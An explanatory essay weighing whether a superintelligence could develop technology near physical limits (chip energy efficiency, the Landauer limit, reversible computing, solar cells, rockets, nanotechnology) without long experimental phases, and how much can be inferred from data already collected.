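# Can superintelligence design technology near physical limits without long experimental phases?

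## What the question asks and who disagrees

A technology's physical limit is the best performance that the laws of physics allow for a given function, such as the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Engineers have usually approached such limits slowly, by building something, finding out what is wrong with it, and building it again. Some forecasters expect that a superintelligence, meaning an AI or a population of AIs far better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, could close most of the remaining gap to these limits within a year or two. Their critics reply that building and testing would still take years or decades, because thinking cannot replace them.

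Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has stated the fast view about as strongly as anyone. She predicts that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will likely invent technology "radically faster than humans could on our own". She expects "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two into this process. Molecular nanotechnology, also known as molecular manufacturing, is a proposed way of building products with machines that place molecules or atoms in chosen positions. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026), an essay for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, quotes her statement as an example of a claim that anyone who follows AI debates will eventually encounter.

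Cotra uses the word "develop", while Denain and Ho restate her claim as one about what AIs could "build" in a couple of years. Designing a spacecraft, building one that works and building a fleet are very different achievements, and it is unclear from the passage which one she means.

The question also combines three separate claims: that such technology is possible, that thinking is the main thing humanity lacks to develop it, and that any remaining testing can be short. Critics of the fast forecast mostly dispute the timing rather than the possibility. Knowing that a technology is possible tells us little about when it will arrive. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued correctly in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and, as Denain and Ho recount, the first rocket reached outer space 41 years later. How soon a superintelligence could develop such technology depends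 mainly on whether thinking is what's in short supply, and on how much testing it could skip or speed up.

Those are also the parts that people have examined least. Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that AIs will improve very quickly once they do all of AI research themselves. But they see almost no work on how a huge supply of excellent AI workers would then lead to nanotechnology in a couple of years. They want researchers to estimate this step separately for each technology and to state their assumptions about the AI.

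They also have an answer for anyone who thinks superintelligence is too strange to reason about. If a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs surely could too. If the expert-level AIs would fail, the smarter ones might still succeed, but anyone arguing that they would has to explain which extra abilities would make the difference.

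### Designing, testing and producing

An experiment here means any deliberate physical test or measurement, from a single laboratory assay to the trial of a full prototype. Computer simulations do not count. The experimental phase of a project is the part spent building, testing and revising physical things before the design works reliably.

How long the experimental phase lasts depends heavily on serial time, the time that must pass because each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose a material needs ten rounds of improvement, each with a month-long test. If every round depends on the results of the last, the work takes ten months whether it is done by one laboratory or a thousand. More laboratories help only if testing more variants at once reduces the number of rounds. Sometimes physics limits how short a round can be. A probe travelling at almost the speed of light to the nearest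 star, a little over four light years away, could not report its safe arrival until more than eight years after launch. If it reported a fault instead, testing a corrected version would take more than eight years again.

A shortage of equipment is a separate obstacle. Bob McGrew, who used to direct research at OpenAI, holds that a lack of physical resources for experiments limits discovery more than a lack of scientists does. His example is AI research, according to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a podcast interview with him. He says that even in 2024, OpenAI was held back by the supply and placement of processors rather than the number of engineers. He estimates that processors are now used for new discoveries at about 35% of optimal efficiency, and thinks that fully automated researchers might raise this to 90%. That would be a one-time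 gain of about 2.5 times, after which hardware would again be the constraint.

McGrew's figures count against the idea that thinking is the only thing missing, but they rest on the assumption that the optimum does not change. A better researcher might get more out of the same processors than anyone now considers possible. An AI-run economy could also build more processors or laboratories, but it could not add to the time available for steps that must happen in sequence.

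Designing a technology, showing that it works and producing it in quantity are separate jobs, and intelligence may not speed them up equally. For example, the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80% went to the plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium. The News India Times article *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence* uses these figures to argue that brilliant minds were a small part of what the bomb required.

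That reading goes a bit too far. Money is a poor measure of time, and some of the 80% paid for thinking, because the plants posed hard problems of science and engineering. Still, even with a perfect bomb design on the first day, the United States would have had no uranium or plutonium to put in it, so a forecast that covers only the design stage leaves out a great deal.

### Why the slow steps come to dominate

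The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, has a page called *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that uses a shopping trip to explain the basic difficulty. A shopper spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour picking groceries off the shelves. The shopper then swaps the horse for a car that is ten times as fast.

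A car ten times as fast as the horse makes the whole trip only two and a half times as fast. It cuts the two hours of travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop stays the same, so the trip takes an hour and twelve minutes instead of three hours. A car a thousand times as fast as the horse would save less than twelve minutes more. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so no vehicle can make the trip more than three times as fast.

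An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do would soon spend nearly all its research time waiting for experimental results.

Forecasts that apply one speed-up to everything overlook that experiments may not speed up as much as thinking. The essay *the future will be weirder than that* supposes that humanity would reach molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes with another 500 years of progress, and estimates that superhuman AI with a hundredfold speed-up could do it in about five. If the speed-up covers experiments too, the estimate assumes the point in dispute. If it covers only thinking, the total is longer. Suppose 25 of the 500 years are spent waiting for tests, and that this time can't be shortened. The other 475 years shrink to less than five, and the total is about 30 years.

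The 25 years is an invented figure, and nobody knows the true one. The example also treats it as fixed, just as the shopping example treats the hour in the shop as fixed. The two sides disagree about whether a very intelligent shopper would need that hour.

### Where people stand

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to the view that thought can replace experiments, but they concede that even a civilisation of incredibly intelligent reasoners must occasionally wait for results. Their main argument is that thinking reduces the need for experiments, and so the time spent on them. A good enough reasoner may notice that old observations already contain the answer, run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of one slow, reliable test, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. *If Anyone Builds It* concludes that the need for data is probably a much weaker constraint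 than it seems, but does not estimate how much weaker.

Human practice gives them some support, because people substitute thinking for testing when tests become more expensive. Software engineers tend to run half-finished programs and fix whatever breaks, since a test costs them almost no money. Builders of space probes think through far more beforehand because a failed launch is a disaster, although space agencies also test their probes extensively on the ground.

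The same page cites the Human Genome Project as a case of clever people easing a bottleneck. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years using improved methods and equipment. The two-year saving is modest. The speed of the final two years is better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, because it shows how fast the work could go with good tools. But the project did not have those tools when it began, and a superintelligence starting on a new technology might also lack the tools it needs.

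Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, has argued the opposite since 2008, when he coined the word "thinkism" in an essay of that name on his blog, The Technium. He was answering a scenario from the Singularity Institute, an organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. In it, an AI works out how to design artificial proteins in a few hours, emails orders to synthesis laboratories, and two days later receives the parts of a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work. He wrote that nobody can learn how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about everything ever published, because the necessary data do not exist yet and collecting them from living things takes days, months or years. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

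Kelly (2017) defines thinkism most clearly in *The AI Cargo Cult*, as the mistaken belief that a shortage of intelligence is all that holds progress back. Hardly anyone believes this literally, and certainly not Yudkowsky and Soares, who accept some waiting. Kelly has "no doubt" that a super AI can accelerate science, but he rules out instant results, in the first minute, hour, day or year after such an AI appears. This directly contradicts a two-day schedule for nanotechnology. His disagreement with Cotra's year or two is much smaller, and he offers no estimate for the years after the first.

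Kelly's examples also support his case better than some others would, because ageing, cancer and particle physics all involve facts about nature that nobody has measured. An engineer who works from well-known physics has less to find out, which is the hope behind K. Eric Drexler's work on molecular manufacturing. Kelly does include one engineering problem, nuclear fusion, but he denies only that an AI could solve it in a day.

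Cotra is among those between these positions, who expect fewer experiments but still many. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she imagines AIs eventually running inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours, but she gives no date. She doubts that physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry's adoption of capable AI by more than a couple of years. This estimate covers adopting AI that already works and leaves open how long a new technology takes to invent. Elsewhere in the newsletter, she writes that once AIs far surpass people at AI research, taking over chip and power production would mainly require deploying AI widely and building enough robots and other machines for it to operate.

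In their published conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the slower view to Cotra. She pictured superintelligent systems directing humans and robots in laboratory research that ends in tiny self-replicating machines, so this path still includes experiments. She said only that it is hard to push the probability of this path very low. That claim sounds much weaker than her "will likely", though the two are not quite comparable, because the conversation was about what might happen within ten years, with the arrival of superintelligence itself in doubt, while her stronger statement takes superintelligence as given. Lee agreed that enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but he thought it plausible that the answer would require a different technological paradigm that would take decades to develop.

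Other forecasts fall inside that range. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. That is a tenfold speed-up, while Cotra's forecast of a year or two suggests a far larger one. The News India Times article is closer to Kelly's view. It accepts that intelligence might improve the hit rate, the share of designs that work when made and tested, but argues that a cure for cancer would still have to wait for experiments on living systems that take years to respond. Even then, a higher hit rate would save time by reducing the number of failed rounds, and avoiding several rounds of a two-year trial can save a decade.

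Much therefore depends on how intelligent the AI is when it makes the attempt. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, Quinn (2026) contrasts an AI that gets nanotechnology right at the first attempt with one that would get there only after a lot of trial and error. The first would need almost no experimental phase. The second would depend on how quickly it could get results from its tests. A compiler returns detailed error messages in milliseconds, while a protein ordered from a synthesis laboratory takes vastly longer to arrive. Unless AI skips the level at which it still needs trial and error, the first superintelligence to try will be at that level, and it will have to fit every round of building and testing it needs into the year or two.

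## How far today's technology is from physical limits

How much a superintelligence would have to achieve in that year or two depends on how far technology still is from its limits, and that distance varies enormously. The best silicon solar cells reach more than four fifths of the efficiency limit for their type, while the chips that run AI may be millions of times less efficient than physics allows. The distance also depends on what the engineer holds fixed, because many famous limits apply only to one way of doing a job.

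### Hard limits and practical ones

No possible machine can create energy, turn all the heat it absorbs into work, or send a signal faster than light. The speed of light already constrains computers. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of NVIDIA's H100 AI chip. Engineers could reduce the energy lost in a chip's wires by spacing them further apart, but signals would then have to travel further in the same clock cycle.

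Practical limits come from current materials, cooling methods and budgets. *Irreversible Bit Erasures in Binary Multipliers* (Hänninen, Takala and Lent) considers a chip from a 2009 industry projection, with ten billion transistors per square centimetre. If every transistor switched at full speed, each square centimetre would give off 360 kilowatts, and air cooling already has difficulty removing 100 watts from that area. The laws of thermodynamics allow such a chip, but nobody knows how to keep its heat from destroying it.

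Hard limits can also be too remote to be useful. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain for the funder Open Philanthropy cites a calculation that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Forecasters who expect technology near physical limits presumably mean something less extreme.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

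The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is a more informative case. A memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1. Erasing it leaves a 0 either way, so the cell no longer shows which value it held before. But the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about the earlier value can't vanish and must pass into the surroundings as heat.

Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2, about 0.69, comes from a bit's two possible states. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Rolf Landauer argued for a minimum of this order in his 1961 paper *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, and most experts accept it. The philosopher John Norton disputes it, arguing in *Hot Mess* that the usual arguments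 misapply Boltzmann's formula for entropy.

A rough research note, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), converts this into a limit for AI chips. One joule pays for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. A chip's basic operation, such as a multiplication, takes in two numbers and produces one. If each number is 8 bits long, 16 bits go in and 8 come out, so the operation loses about 8 bits, and Forethought allows 10 to cover the intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in 2025 managed about 10¹³, so the gap was a factor of three million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

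The figure for current chips still holds. NVIDIA lists 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second for a 100-megawatt data centre full of its newer Rubin chips, or 7 × 10¹² operations per joule.

The allowance of 10 erasures is much less certain. It is close to the mathematical minimum for multiplication, which Hänninen and colleagues worked out for whole numbers. A product of zero could have come from any of 511 pairs of 8-bit numbers, and it takes 9 bits to record which. But the best standard circuit they examined loses up to 512 bits on the same multiplication, which would shrink the gap from three million to about 60,000. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 3,000 transistors for an 8-bit multiplication, and present chips erase roughly one bit whenever a transistor switches. If all 3,000 switch, the gap is about 10,000.

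Other estimates find even less room. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calculates that an Intel server processor would be only three orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit if, as a pessimistic extreme, each of its 4.3 billion transistors discarded a bit. A post on LessWrong, *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, finds ten orders of magnitude between a PlayStation 5 and the limit, but attributes six of them to the number of erasures in each operation. These estimates assume today's circuits, so their high erasure counts are a better guide to what known designs allow. A superintelligent designer would presumably change the circuits, so Forethought's low count seems the better guide to what physics allows.

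Counting only the final output makes the gap far larger. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes a study that treats each token, the chunk of text a language model produces at one step, as 12 bits. By that measure, AI chips use about 50 quintillion (5 × 10¹⁹) times the minimum energy needed to erase those bits. That minimum leaves out the computation that chooses the bits. Nobody knows how few erasures it takes to write a good sentence, so we can't infer much from this ratio about how efficient a chip could be.

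The need for reliability also limits how much of the gap can be closed. A switch that used only kT ln 2 of energy would often flip by accident, because random thermal motion involves similar energies. Ho and colleagues expect reliable storage to need ten to a hundred times as much, which would reduce Forethought's figure by one or two orders of magnitude. Heat would remain a problem even at the limit. If devices one nanometre across covered a chip and each erased a bit a billion times a second, the chip would give off almost 300 watts per square centimetre.

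Ho and colleagues also estimate how much more energy-efficient chips could become if they keep using digital circuits that store bits as electric charge and lose the energy of that charge at every switch. They add up the minimum energy needed to switch the transistors and to charge the wires between them. The wires matter a great deal because sending one bit across a current chip takes about four times as much energy as a whole 16-bit operation. Their middle estimate is 207 times the efficiency of the H100, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five. Forethought uses this result to estimate that current methods leave room for a roughly 200-fold improvement.

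### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. If it also runs slowly enough, the energy per operation can in principle fall towards zero.

Clearing intermediate results by reversing steps instead of erasing takes memory and extra steps. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, analyse long calculations whose intermediate results do not all fit in memory. Memory for one more result doubles the length of the longest calculation that a computer can clean up without erasing, but a calculation near that maximum length then takes nearly three times as many steps. The schedule that uses the least energy often mixes reversing with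 erasing. Suppose that memory holds four results, a reversible step uses one unit of energy, and an erasure uses eight. Erasing every old result uses nine units for each stage of the calculation. The best schedule for a long calculation advances four stages with nine reversible steps and one erasure, which uses 17 units, or 4.25 per stage, about half as much.

Reducing energy loss also requires slower operation. Ordinary chips change voltages abruptly and lose the stored energy as heat, whereas the circuits in *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026) change them gradually and return most of the charge to the power supply. Taking twice as long halves the loss, up to the point where leaking current cancels the gain. Because a chip at half speed also does half as many operations per second, it uses a quarter of the power. FirstPrinciples explains that two such chips can do the original work for half the electricity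 bill, but this requires buying a second chip. A computer that came very close to zero loss this way would need a huge amount of hardware to work quickly, so it would become too expensive long before it reached physical limits.

The reversible chips built so far have saved much less energy than theory permits. The startup Vaire Computing tested one that used around 30% less energy than a traditional chip on the same computations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that made similar test chips, none of which scaled up enough for commercial use. He mainly blames losses in the inductors, which store energy between cycles. Engineers had identified this problem by 1993.

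Superconducting circuits come much closer to the limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder that loses 24 kT per junction, about 35 times kT ln 2. But superconducting circuits have to be kept very cold, and refrigeration also uses energy.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, a specialist in reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, said he knew of no fundamental limit on how far engineers could improve the trade-off between energy and speed. But he thought the transition to reversible computing might take decades, even after researchers had solved the fundamental problems. He estimated that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, while conventional computing had received trillions. Because the field has received so little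 funding, its slow progress so far is weak evidence about what a vast population of AI researchers could do.

### Solar cells, engines, batteries and materials

A solar cell with one light-absorbing junction can turn at most 33.7% of sunlight into electricity, which is called the Shockley-Queisser limit. Light with too little energy passes through the cell, and light with more than enough loses the excess as heat. The manufacturer LONGi reached 28.13% with a silicon cell in April 2026, up from 28.04% in January, according to China Daily's *Longi sets world records for silicon solar cell and module efficiency* (2026). The record for a complete silicon panel is slightly lower, at 26.4%, according to the standard efficiency tables described in pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026).

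Engineers have avoided the single-junction limit by stacking two materials that absorb different parts of the spectrum. As with reversible computing, changing the method changed the limit. LONGi reports an efficiency of 35.5% for such a tandem cell, against a theoretical limit of up to 43%.

Heat engines and rockets are also close to their limits. Carnot's formula for the maximum efficiency of a heat engine is 1 minus the ratio of the cold temperature to the hot one, both in kelvin. For a gas turbine that runs at about 1,600°C and releases waste heat at 25°C, this is 84%. The best power stations that combine gas and steam turbines reach roughly 64%. Burning hydrogen with oxygen releases about 13.4 megajoules per kilogram of propellant. If all of that energy went into moving the exhaust, it would leave the rocket at 5.2 kilometres per second. The best engines reach around 4.6 kilometres per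 second.

Batteries and structural materials are further from their physical limits. The reaction of lithium with oxygen could supply about 3,500 watt-hours per kilogram of reactants, while the best lithium-ion cells store around 500 watt-hours per kilogram. A perfect sheet of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, can bear a stress of about 130 gigapascals before its bonds break. The strongest commercial carbon fibre, which contains many flaws, fails at about 8 gigapascals.

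| Technology | Best today | Limit | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen-oxygen rocket, exhaust speed | about 4.6 km/s | 5.2 km/s | 1.1 times |
| Silicon solar cell (China Daily) | 28.1% | 33.7% for one junction | 1.2 times |
| Tandem solar cell (LONGi) | 35.5% | 43% | 1.2 times |
| Gas and steam power station | about 64% | 84% (Carnot) | 1.3 times |
| Lithium battery, energy per kilogram | about 500 Wh | about 3,500 Wh | 7 times |
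| Carbon material, strength | about 8 GPa | about 130 GPa | 16 times |
| AI chip, current methods (Ho and colleagues) | 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule (16-bit, H100) | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 200 times |
| AI chip, 10 erasures per operation (Forethought) | 7 × 10¹² operations per joule (8-bit, Rubin) | 3 × 10¹⁹ | about 4 million times |

No amount of intelligence could make a hydrogen-oxygen rocket much better in this respect. With an exhaust speed of 5.2 kilometres per second, a ship would need fuel that outweighed it by a factor with about 2,500 digits to reach even a tenth of the speed of light. The near-light-speed spacecraft in Cotra's forecast would therefore need another kind of propulsion, and engineers have far less experience with the alternatives.

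A technology whose efficiency is close to the physical limit can still improve greatly in other ways. A solar panel no more efficient than today's would be a great advance if it cost a tenth as much.

### What living cells show

Cells contain molecular machines far more intricate than anything people can build. The ribosome joins amino acids in a specified order to make proteins, with each atom bonded in its proper place. Some bacteria can double in number about every ten minutes. Bacteria show that machines can assemble products from molecules and make copies of themselves.

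Ribosomes are good evidence that molecular machines can work, but they do not show whether the proposed artificial ones would. Ribosomes work in water and make one family of products, whereas the more ambitious proposals for molecular manufacturing involve stiff parts that work in a vacuum and make many kinds of product cheaply. No known organism contains such a system. Cells also do not show that anyone could design one without testing, since evolution produced the ribosome through an immense amount of trial and error.

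Biology is also a poor guide to how closely machines can approach the Landauer limit. A typical nerve impulse in the brain's cortex dissipates 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT, according to Carlsmith, and Frank saw no evidence that living things attempt anything like reversible computing. The brain may nevertheless be much more efficient than current chips. One of Carlsmith's ranges for the computing power needed to match it goes up to 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that upper end, the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, would be some 700 times as efficient as a Rubin data centre, but still thousands of times less efficient than Forethought's limit allows. Some of the lower estimates Carlsmith considers would make the brain no more efficient than the data centre.

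### Better than today or close to the limit

Computers could improve greatly on today's technology and still be far from physical limits. An AI that achieved the 200-fold efficiency gain available within current methods would make computing much cheaper to run, but its chips would still be about 20,000 times less efficient than Forethought's limit. Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of AI chips has recently doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, engineers would need about 21 years to achieve the 200-fold gain and nearly 60 to reach Forethought's limit.

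Gains beyond the 200-fold improvement would probably also be harder to plan without experiments. Engineers have measured the kinds of device involved in that improvement for decades, but most of the remaining gains would need devices that nobody has built at scale. A superintelligence would often have good reason to stop well short of a limit anyway, because a design close to one leaves little margin for even small errors in the predictions behind it. A forecast of computers near physical limits within two years could therefore fail even if AI delivered machines a thousand times as efficient as today's.

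## How much can be inferred from data already collected

If the facts that a new technology depends on are already in the scientific record, a superintelligence could use them without waiting for new experiments. Yudkowsky thinks the record contains far more than people have noticed. His critics reply that much of what an engineer needs to know can't be inferred from it. The two sides have mostly argued over thought experiments, but protein science now offers a real case, in which AI has extracted a great deal from existing data and laboratories have tested the results.

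### The argument of *That Alien Message*

Yudkowsky made his case in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*, set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people like Einstein are common. One day the stars begin to flicker, one star each second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so every flicker carries one bit. The flickering stops after a month and a half, and 4,194,304 bits. People work out that the bits form a picture with 512 columns and 256 rows, and that it may show objects in a world with five dimensions of space. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the fifth picture, their theory of that world's physics predicts almost exactly what they see.

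Like these people, a fast AI would have ages to think between observations. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

Yudkowsky accepts that, on average, one new bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Repeated information adds nothing, and a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But these limits still allow a lot to be inferred from little data. Ten well-chosen bits can identify one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits before compression. A program that simulated the known laws of physics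 might be only several thousand bits long, if it had unlimited time to run.

Yudkowsky's standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of reasoning that considers every hypothesis a computer could run. It starts by giving simpler hypotheses more probability, then updates the probabilities using the data. No real machine could carry it out, because it would need infinite computing power. Yudkowsky would bet that even a superintelligence would fall far short of it.

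The story also contains some evidence for the other side, since even its civilisation of brilliant people needs new data, although remarkably little. After the first picture, two theories survive: the five-dimensional world, and a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The civilisation thinks about them for years without settling the matter. The first 128 bits of the second picture settle it, and the third picture forces a major revision of the winning theory.

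### What three frames leave out

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal accepts that a few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre would shift further than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A few more frames would show that it falls with constant acceleration. After that, extra frames would add very little.

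In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, which is a much broader claim than constant acceleration. The frames also fit many other explanations. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might accelerate unless something stops them, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. General relativity itself implies that nobody in a small closed room could tell whether the room was on an accelerating spaceship or on a planet.

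titotal adds that Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, which a reasoner who prefers simple theories should find implausible. This objection is weaker than the others. Solomonoff induction penalises long descriptions rather than large objects, and a huge mass takes only a few more digits to write down.

The frames also show no detectable gravitational attraction between ordinary objects. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. If nothing else acted on them for ten seconds, each would move about 1.3 nanometres, roughly the width of a dozen hydrogen atoms. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller because the calculation doesn't divide by the apple's mass.)

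A webcam also couldn't show how gravity changes with distance. As an object falls one metre, the force on it grows by about three parts in ten million under Newton's inverse-square law, and would grow by about five under an inverse-cube law. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in the 1790s, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts.

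titotal and Yudkowsky are not arguing about quite the same claim. titotal takes the passage to mean that the AI would consider general relativity fairly probable, whereas Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be under consideration. The difference matters to an engineer, who can't safely rely on a theory just because someone has thought of it.

A superintelligence would start with the whole scientific literature, and titotal acknowledges that it would be far less constrained than an AI with a few frames of video. It could probably also draw conclusions from the same measurements much faster than people did. But the literature would still lack any measurements that nobody has made.

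### When two theories predict the same data

The same evidence can fit more than one theory, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Reasoning can rank such theories, for example by how simple they are, but it cannot show which is correct if they predict exactly the same data. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, multiplies the odds between two theories by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is under the first theory divided by how probable it is under the second. If both theories predict exactly the same data, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

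Suppose an engineer wants to use a new alloy at 900°C, but all existing measurements of its strength were taken below 600°C. Theory A implies that the alloy will stay strong at 900°C, while theory B implies that it will weaken sharply above 700°C. Theory A is simpler, so the engineer starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. Both theories predict the same strength below 600°C, so each existing measurement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a thousand of them leave the odds at 9 to 1.

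Now the engineer tests one sample at 900°C. Suppose it has a 95% chance of holding if A is true and a 5% chance if B is true, so the likelihood ratio is 19. If the sample holds, the odds rise to 171 to 1, and the probability of A becomes 99.4%. If it breaks, the odds fall to 9 to 19, and the probability drops to 32%. This one afternoon's test changes the odds more than a thousand old measurements do, because the theories predict different results for it.

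A superintelligence might still avoid the test by finding other evidence. For example, a long calculation might show that theory B also implies a faint irregularity in how the alloy absorbs heat. Laboratories might have measured the alloy's heat absorption years ago for other reasons, without realizing that the results could help decide between A and B. If each of twenty independent records were only twice as likely under A as under B, together they would multiply the odds in favor of A by 2²⁰, or about a million.

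Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing in cases like this, where two theories only seem to make the same predictions because nobody has done the calculation. It depends on the records being independent. If all twenty came from one faulty instrument, they would provide little more evidence than one. Computing the alloy's strength directly from known physics would also avoid the test, if the computation were feasible.

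Both sides can accept all of this. Yudkowsky himself makes the point about the thousand uninformative measurements in his remark about zero correlation. The two sides disagree about how often useful old records exist.

### Mercury's orbit and the 1919 eclipse

*If Anyone Builds It* offers general relativity as a real example of how much can be inferred from data already collected. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's theory leaves about 43 arcseconds of this turning per century unexplained, a little over a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers had known this since 1859. Einstein's theory accounted for the discrepancy with no adjustable numbers. Yet many scientists waited to accept it until the solar eclipse of 1919, when Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington's teams photographed stars near the Sun and measured how far its gravity bent their light.

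Yudkowsky and Soares think a better reasoner would not have waited for new predictions to be tested. In their view, scientists insist on such tests because people are too good at adjusting a theory to fit results they already know, and an AI without that bias could skip them.

Bayes' rule does not take into account when an observation was made, so old data can count as evidence for or against a new theory. Old data helped Einstein reject an early version of general relativity. In 1913, he and Michele Besso calculated that it explained only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century of Mercury's precession that Newtonian gravity could not account for.

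The eclipse was a real test of the theory, however. The website describes an eight-year wait, but Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, only three and a half years before the eclipse. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, he was predicting half the correct bending of light, and a successful expedition then would have contradicted him. Mercury's orbit alone did not settle the question either. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall had shown that a tiny change to Newton's inverse-square law would also fit the orbit, and that change gave no reason to expect Einstein's figure for light.

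Thinking could replace much of the testing because astronomers had already spent generations measuring Mercury's position, and Newton's and Einstein's theories disagreed about where the planet should be. The website's suggestions for faster tests also depend on equipment. A clock on a satellite could test Einstein's theory in less than a day, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but nobody had a satellite in 1915.

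An experiment could show how much more people might have inferred from existing data with better reasoning. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an AI only what people knew before some historical breakthrough and seeing whether it makes the discovery. Removing every hint of later knowledge would be difficult. Repeating the test with earlier and earlier cut-off dates would be especially useful for estimating how soon the discovery could have been made. An AI that found general relativity from the data of 1860 would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view than one that needed the data of 1914.

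### Knowing the rules and finding them out

Engineers also learn by practice, but Thane Ruthenis argues in the LessWrong essay *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* that people overrate hands-on experience. He says that to work out which actions will succeed, someone needs to know the goal and the structure of the environment, meaning the rules by which things in it behave. In his view, anyone who knows both has nothing further to learn from practice, though they may still need time to work out the consequences.

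Someone who had forgotten how to play tic-tac-toe could see that the centre is a good opening move as soon as they reread the rules. Ruthenis thinks practice seems necessary because it is usually the easiest way to discover the rules, and because trained habits work faster than deliberate thought. He concludes that a superintelligence could succeed on its first attempt even in a field as unfamiliar as nanotechnology.

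Several commenters objected that Ruthenis had assumed the thing in dispute. People experiment, they argued, because they don't know the structure of the environment. One gave the example of a pinball table with worn bumpers and slight irregularities in its surface, and said that no intelligence could play it expertly on the first try from a photograph, because the photograph wouldn't show those flaws. Another complained that Ruthenis had not named any major engineering breakthrough that people achieved without practical experience.

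Ruthenis conceded that he should have discussed environments whose structure is hidden. But he pointed out that the missing information doesn't have to come from practice at the task itself. Small experiments without rockets could, in principle, teach someone enough to build a rocket that works the first time. He also thought the pinball example was misleading, because the laws of physics are much simpler than a worn table and almost everything we observe carries some information about them.

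The pinball commenter partly agreed, saying that rolling a ball across the table from several directions, or scanning the table with sensors, could replace the thousands of games a human player would need. The commenter described the remaining disagreement as whether 500 years of research could be compressed into five weeks or into 50 years.

Ruthenis's argument works better for general laws than for particular facts. The same laws affect every experiment, so an AI can look for them almost anywhere, while the flaws in a particular table affect only that table. New technology usually depends on both. A new alloy obeys familiar physics, but its behaviour also depends on impurities and tiny cracks, which an AI can learn about from papers on other alloys only to the extent that the alloys are alike.

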